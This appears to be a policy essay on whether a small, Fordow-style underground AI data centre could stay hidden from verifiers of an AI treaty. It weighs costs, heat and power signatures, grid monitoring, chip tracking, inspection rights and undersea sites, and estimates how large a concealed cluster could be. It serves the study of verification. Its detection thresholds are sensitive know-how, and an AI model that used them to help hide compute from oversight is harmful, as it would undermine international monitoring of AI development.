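The case that building underground adds little cost assumes a well-chosen site, with sound rock, cold water beside it and a strong grid connection nearby. It also assumes that the builder pays the middle price for excavating rock and finishes the tunnel before the chips arrive, and that small size adds no cost, as CoreWeave's Norwegian site suggests. Higher running costs would add little. Foxconn estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year and that the hardware loses six times that in value each year. If the hall used a tenth more electricity than an ordinary site, the extra bill would be about $2 million a year.

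The high-cost case assumes rock that is expensive to excavate and a site that must protect or duplicate all its power and cooling equipment. It also attributes the whole cost difference between Epoch AI's two models to small size, and adds the cost of a two-year delay at 8% a year, the rate used for Fordow. The middle case uses Hong Kong's prices plus an allowance for what they omit, half the cost of protecting power and cooling, and a six-month delay.

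| Part of the penalty | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Protected power, backup and cooling | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Small size | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Delay | 0% | 4% | 17% |
| Combined cost penalty | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The middle case is the most plausible for a single hall that has to survive an attack but can stop computing for a while afterwards. Its penalty happens to match the 1.2 for Fordow's construction, though Fordow's penalty came from the rock and here more of it comes from equipment and delay. The small case describes a commercial site like Lefdal better than a military one, since it includes no protection beyond the rock. The large case probably exaggerates the effect of small size, and without that its penalty is about 1.5.

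Even the large case does not include the cost of keeping the chips running through a long siege. That would require a power station inside the mountain and a way to remove heat from both the engines and the racks. Enough cold water to cool just the racks for a month would add another 11% to the cost of the site.

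## Whether a small buried AI site could stay hidden

A hardened AI hall of Fordow's size would probably cost about a fifth more than an ordinary one if its owner did not try to hide it. Hiding it would be harder than hiding Fordow was. Satellites photographed Fordow's tunnels for years before Western agencies agreed on the tunnels' purpose, because a centrifuge plant shows little on the outside. The same hall filled with AI chips would use about 25 times as much electricity, nearly all of which would have to leave the mountain as heat.

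### Power and heat

R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the Physics Today article on centrifuges, thinks secret enrichment plants are very hard to find. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) pointed to evidence that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make weapons material. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Kemp called detecting such a programme "enormously difficult".

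Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, modelled a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani design with steel rotors. At 5 separative work units (SWU) each, they would produce 5,000 SWU a year, just short of what is needed to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. Habib estimated that the plant would use about 200 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, and thought its low power use and small area would make it very hard to find in satellite images.

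Computing needs far more power than enrichment. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 20,000 would draw 32 megawatts, enough for 26,000 American homes, and would need at least 5,000 square metres. Parshall's figure is higher per chip mainly because it includes cooling.

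| Site | Power | Floor area | Power per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bomb-a-year centrifuge plant (Habib) | 0.2 MW | 500 m² | 400 W |
| Fordow's main hall, estimated | 0.5 MW | 3,250 m² | 160 W |
| The same hall full of AI racks, without cooling | 12.7 MW | 3,250 m² | 3,900 W |
| 20,000 H100s (Parshall) | 32 MW | At least 5,000 m² | Up to 6,400 W |
| 100,000 H100s (Scher and Thiergart) | 130 MW | – | – |

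By this measure an AI hall is closer to the old gaseous-diffusion plants, at 10,000 watts per square metre, than to any centrifuge plant.

Rock hides a hall from cameras, but it conducts heat poorly. If the walls of a Fordow-sized hall were 20°C warmer than the surrounding granite, only about 0.1 megawatts would be flowing into the rock after a year, by a standard conduction estimate. That is a fifth of the heat from Fordow's centrifuges and less than 1% of the heat from the AI racks. Pipes or shafts have to carry the rest of the heat to cooling equipment or a body of water, and the site also needs electricity from outside.

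Fordow also had chillers and transformers outside its halls, but they were small enough to have belonged to almost any underground site. Equipment for 15 megawatts would leave far fewer possibilities, but it would not prove that the site was for AI, since mines, smelters and cryptocurrency operations also use that much power.

### What outsiders can see at each size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses how well verifiers could find clusters of four sizes under a future treaty limiting AI development. Countries would declare their AI chips and let others monitor them. The table shows the paper's assessments for clusters that nobody is trying to hide, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

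| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs on the outside | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Infeasible from its appearance |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of about 2,000 m² | Mostly possible |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same signs on a much larger scale | Possible |

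Cooling equipment is the main feature that could reveal a small site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look unusual. Searching for smaller clusters also means checking more candidates. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

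Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were actively hiding it, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's program for detecting data centres in satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A program that recognises buildings would also have less to detect at a mountain, where only the entrances, power line and cooling equipment are visible.

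More efficient chips let a site do more computing without drawing more power. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s or, at the power per rack assumed for the Fordow-sized hall, Vera Rubin chips equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Even with Vera Rubin chips, the hall would draw 15.5 megawatts for 35,000 H100-equivalents, which is still above the 10-megawatt line.

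In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called infrared imaging a particularly promising way to find hidden data centres because the heat from GPUs is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre might stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. They add that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but these may not distinguish a data centre from other tunnels.

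### Power meters and inspections

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, starts from electricity records and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The smallest cluster in the paper has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Including servers and cooling, the cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes.

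Few businesses use electricity so evenly. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 measured buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites that each drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with the amount recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

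A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory is harder to pick out, so Parshall calculates how many sites inspectors would have to visit at random. If they visit a share f of the possible sites, and n of those sites contain hidden clusters, their chance of missing every one is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough to contain one. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of these sites over the two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

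If there is only one hidden site, like Fordow, the formula implies that inspectors would have to visit 95% of the candidates to have a 95% chance of finding it. But a large cluster could be hidden in far fewer places. By Parshall's estimate, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough power to mask that of 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could visit them all.

The probability of detection needed to deter a builder depends on what the builder stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, which says that a rational builder goes ahead only if

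probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from hiding a site equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a government from trying. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%. A government that thought advanced AI would decide a war might accept very poor odds of staying hidden.

These results depend on the verifier being able to trust the meters and on inspectors finding whatever is there. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. These assumptions suit a government policing companies on its own territory but fit Iran poorly, since a state that hides a site usually controls the utility that supplies it. Wasil and colleagues mention that spies might obtain grid data, but an agency could not count on that. Inspection rights can also fail, as the IAEA has found at the Isfahan enrichment plant.

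### Following the chips

Centrifuge plants can also be too small to find. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking instead for the conversion plants that make centrifuge feed, because traces of uranium compounds in the air might reveal them.

Scher and Thiergart similarly propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need and that one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. If verifiers tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that had left the factory before tracking began.

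Researchers already cannot trace many AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they use as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

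The bound is a very loose limit on a single site. It assumes that one owner holds every missing chip, and a million H100s would need at least a gigawatt, so their power use and heat would expose them long before a chip count was complete. The bound does not rule out a small site, because a Fordow-sized hall would hold 35,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of a million. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI has located the sites of only about 15% of the chips.

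An AI site would be easier to hide than Fordow was mainly in that chips are tracked far less closely than uranium was. Inspectors would have noticed if anyone had diverted a year's feed for Fordow from Natanz, but the chips for an AI hall could easily go unnoticed in today's records.

The accounts would become more useful over time. Once verifiers track new chips, the untraced stock can only shrink and age. That stock loses value faster if better chips keep arriving, but a treaty strict enough to track every chip might also slow their arrival.

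### Six layers of verification

The most systematic plan is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself:

| Layer | How it could reveal a hidden cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to work unless they comply | Existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing |
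| Devices that read data passing between chips | Tamper-proof servers lock if their owner breaks the rules | Needs new hardware |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signs | Inspectors check where samples of chips are, from manufacture to disposal | Existing chips are hard to trace |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the site | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
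| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

The devices and sensors in the second and third layers mainly monitor chips at declared sites. Tamper-proof servers and checks on chips' locations deal with undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues say each of these measures could be paired with either layer. The last three layers could start quickly, but the first three still need years of research.

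Baker and colleagues rate satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and information from data-centre suppliers as only supplementary, because a determined state could get round each of them. Satellite images alone were not enough at Fordow either.

An AI project would give a verifier more potential informants than a small centrifuge plant would. Kemp thought a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant. Developers credited 287 people with OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 with Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 with Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues.

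If each person who knows the secret had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak would be 26% with 30 people and 94% with 287. The 1% is invented, and most of the people who train a model need not know where the chips are, but the counts also leave out builders, electricians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues warn that staff numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the work, which would weaken the three layers that depend on people.

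Buying the equipment would also leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs records for surges in chip imports and asking banks to report unusual purchases. The racks for a Fordow-sized hall would cost about $500 million, 25 times the price Kemp gives for a whole centrifuge plant, and the builder would have to buy them from one of very few manufacturers.

### Data centres under the sea

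Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres, another unusual place to put AI chips. These are sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to the shore by cables and cooled by seawater. The few that exist are small. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and in May 2026 a partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts.

One paper examined whether a state could train a frontier model with 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Supplying 150 to 200 megawatts by cable looked feasible, and cooling would be easier than on land. Repairs were the worst obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults need somebody to unplug a part or clean a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A rich state could install many spares, but that would be very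 expensive and slow.

A site buried in rock would be easier to repair, because technicians could walk in. At Meta's rate, the 3,960 GPUs in a Fordow-sized hall would have about two interruptions a day.

The sea hides heat much better than a mountain does. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal water, an underwater site would warm the surface by less than the temperature varies naturally, so satellites would probably miss it. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds, and the microphones would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters.

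Construction is much easier to see. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs, and their movements can be tracked. The few shipyards that can build the capsules are also well known. Ships would have to keep returning to make repairs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished site might stay hidden, but that verifiers would more likely find it during construction or maintenance if they were already watching.

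They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places, because both are easier to build discreetly and to maintain, though they may be easier to find once they are running. Fordow only partly supports the claim that underground sites are easier to build discreetly, since its tunnelling was visible from the start.

### How large a hidden site could be

Researchers' estimates of the largest cluster that could stay hidden differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because they imagine different verifiers.

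| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parshall | Grid data can often reveal clusters of 16 H100s | Honest meters, inspectors with access, no off-grid power |
| Scher and Thiergart | A state could probably hide 5,000 chips (6 MW); searching for sites may work above 50,000 | A rich state that already has the chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Verifiers cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 | Active concealment, judged from public research |
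| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 might escape notice on the seabed once running | Nobody noticed the construction |

Scher and Thiergart's assumptions are the closest to Fordow's circumstances. On their figures, it is uncertain whether the Fordow-sized hall could stay hidden. It has 3,960 chips, fewer than the 5,000 they think a state could hide, but it draws two and a half times as much power as their example. Foreign agencies looking for such a site would probably notice the tunnelling, the power supply and the cooling equipment, and would suspect AI sooner than they suspected centrifuges at Fordow. A site of a few megawatts would have a much better chance of staying hidden.

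Detection might still come too late. Parshall calculates that under a treaty that slowed progress, a training run would be worth continuing for up to about two years, after which a run started later on better hardware would overtake it. At today's pace of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Fordow enriched nothing while it was secret, but an AI site that stayed secret for two years after its chips arrived could finish an entire training run. The verifier's best chance to find such a site is therefore during construction, as it was at Fordow.

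Keeping a site small enough to hide limits its computing power, so a hidden hall would be far behind in an open race. Parshall's figures give a rough scale: about 20,000 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁷ operations. At the same rate per chip, 5,000 H100s would need eight years, and the Fordow-sized hall would need about 14 months. A site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the size Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach, would need under 11 days.

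The same hall could matter a great deal under a treaty. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Even 5,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ in about a month.

The computing needed for a given ability is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre close to that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's.
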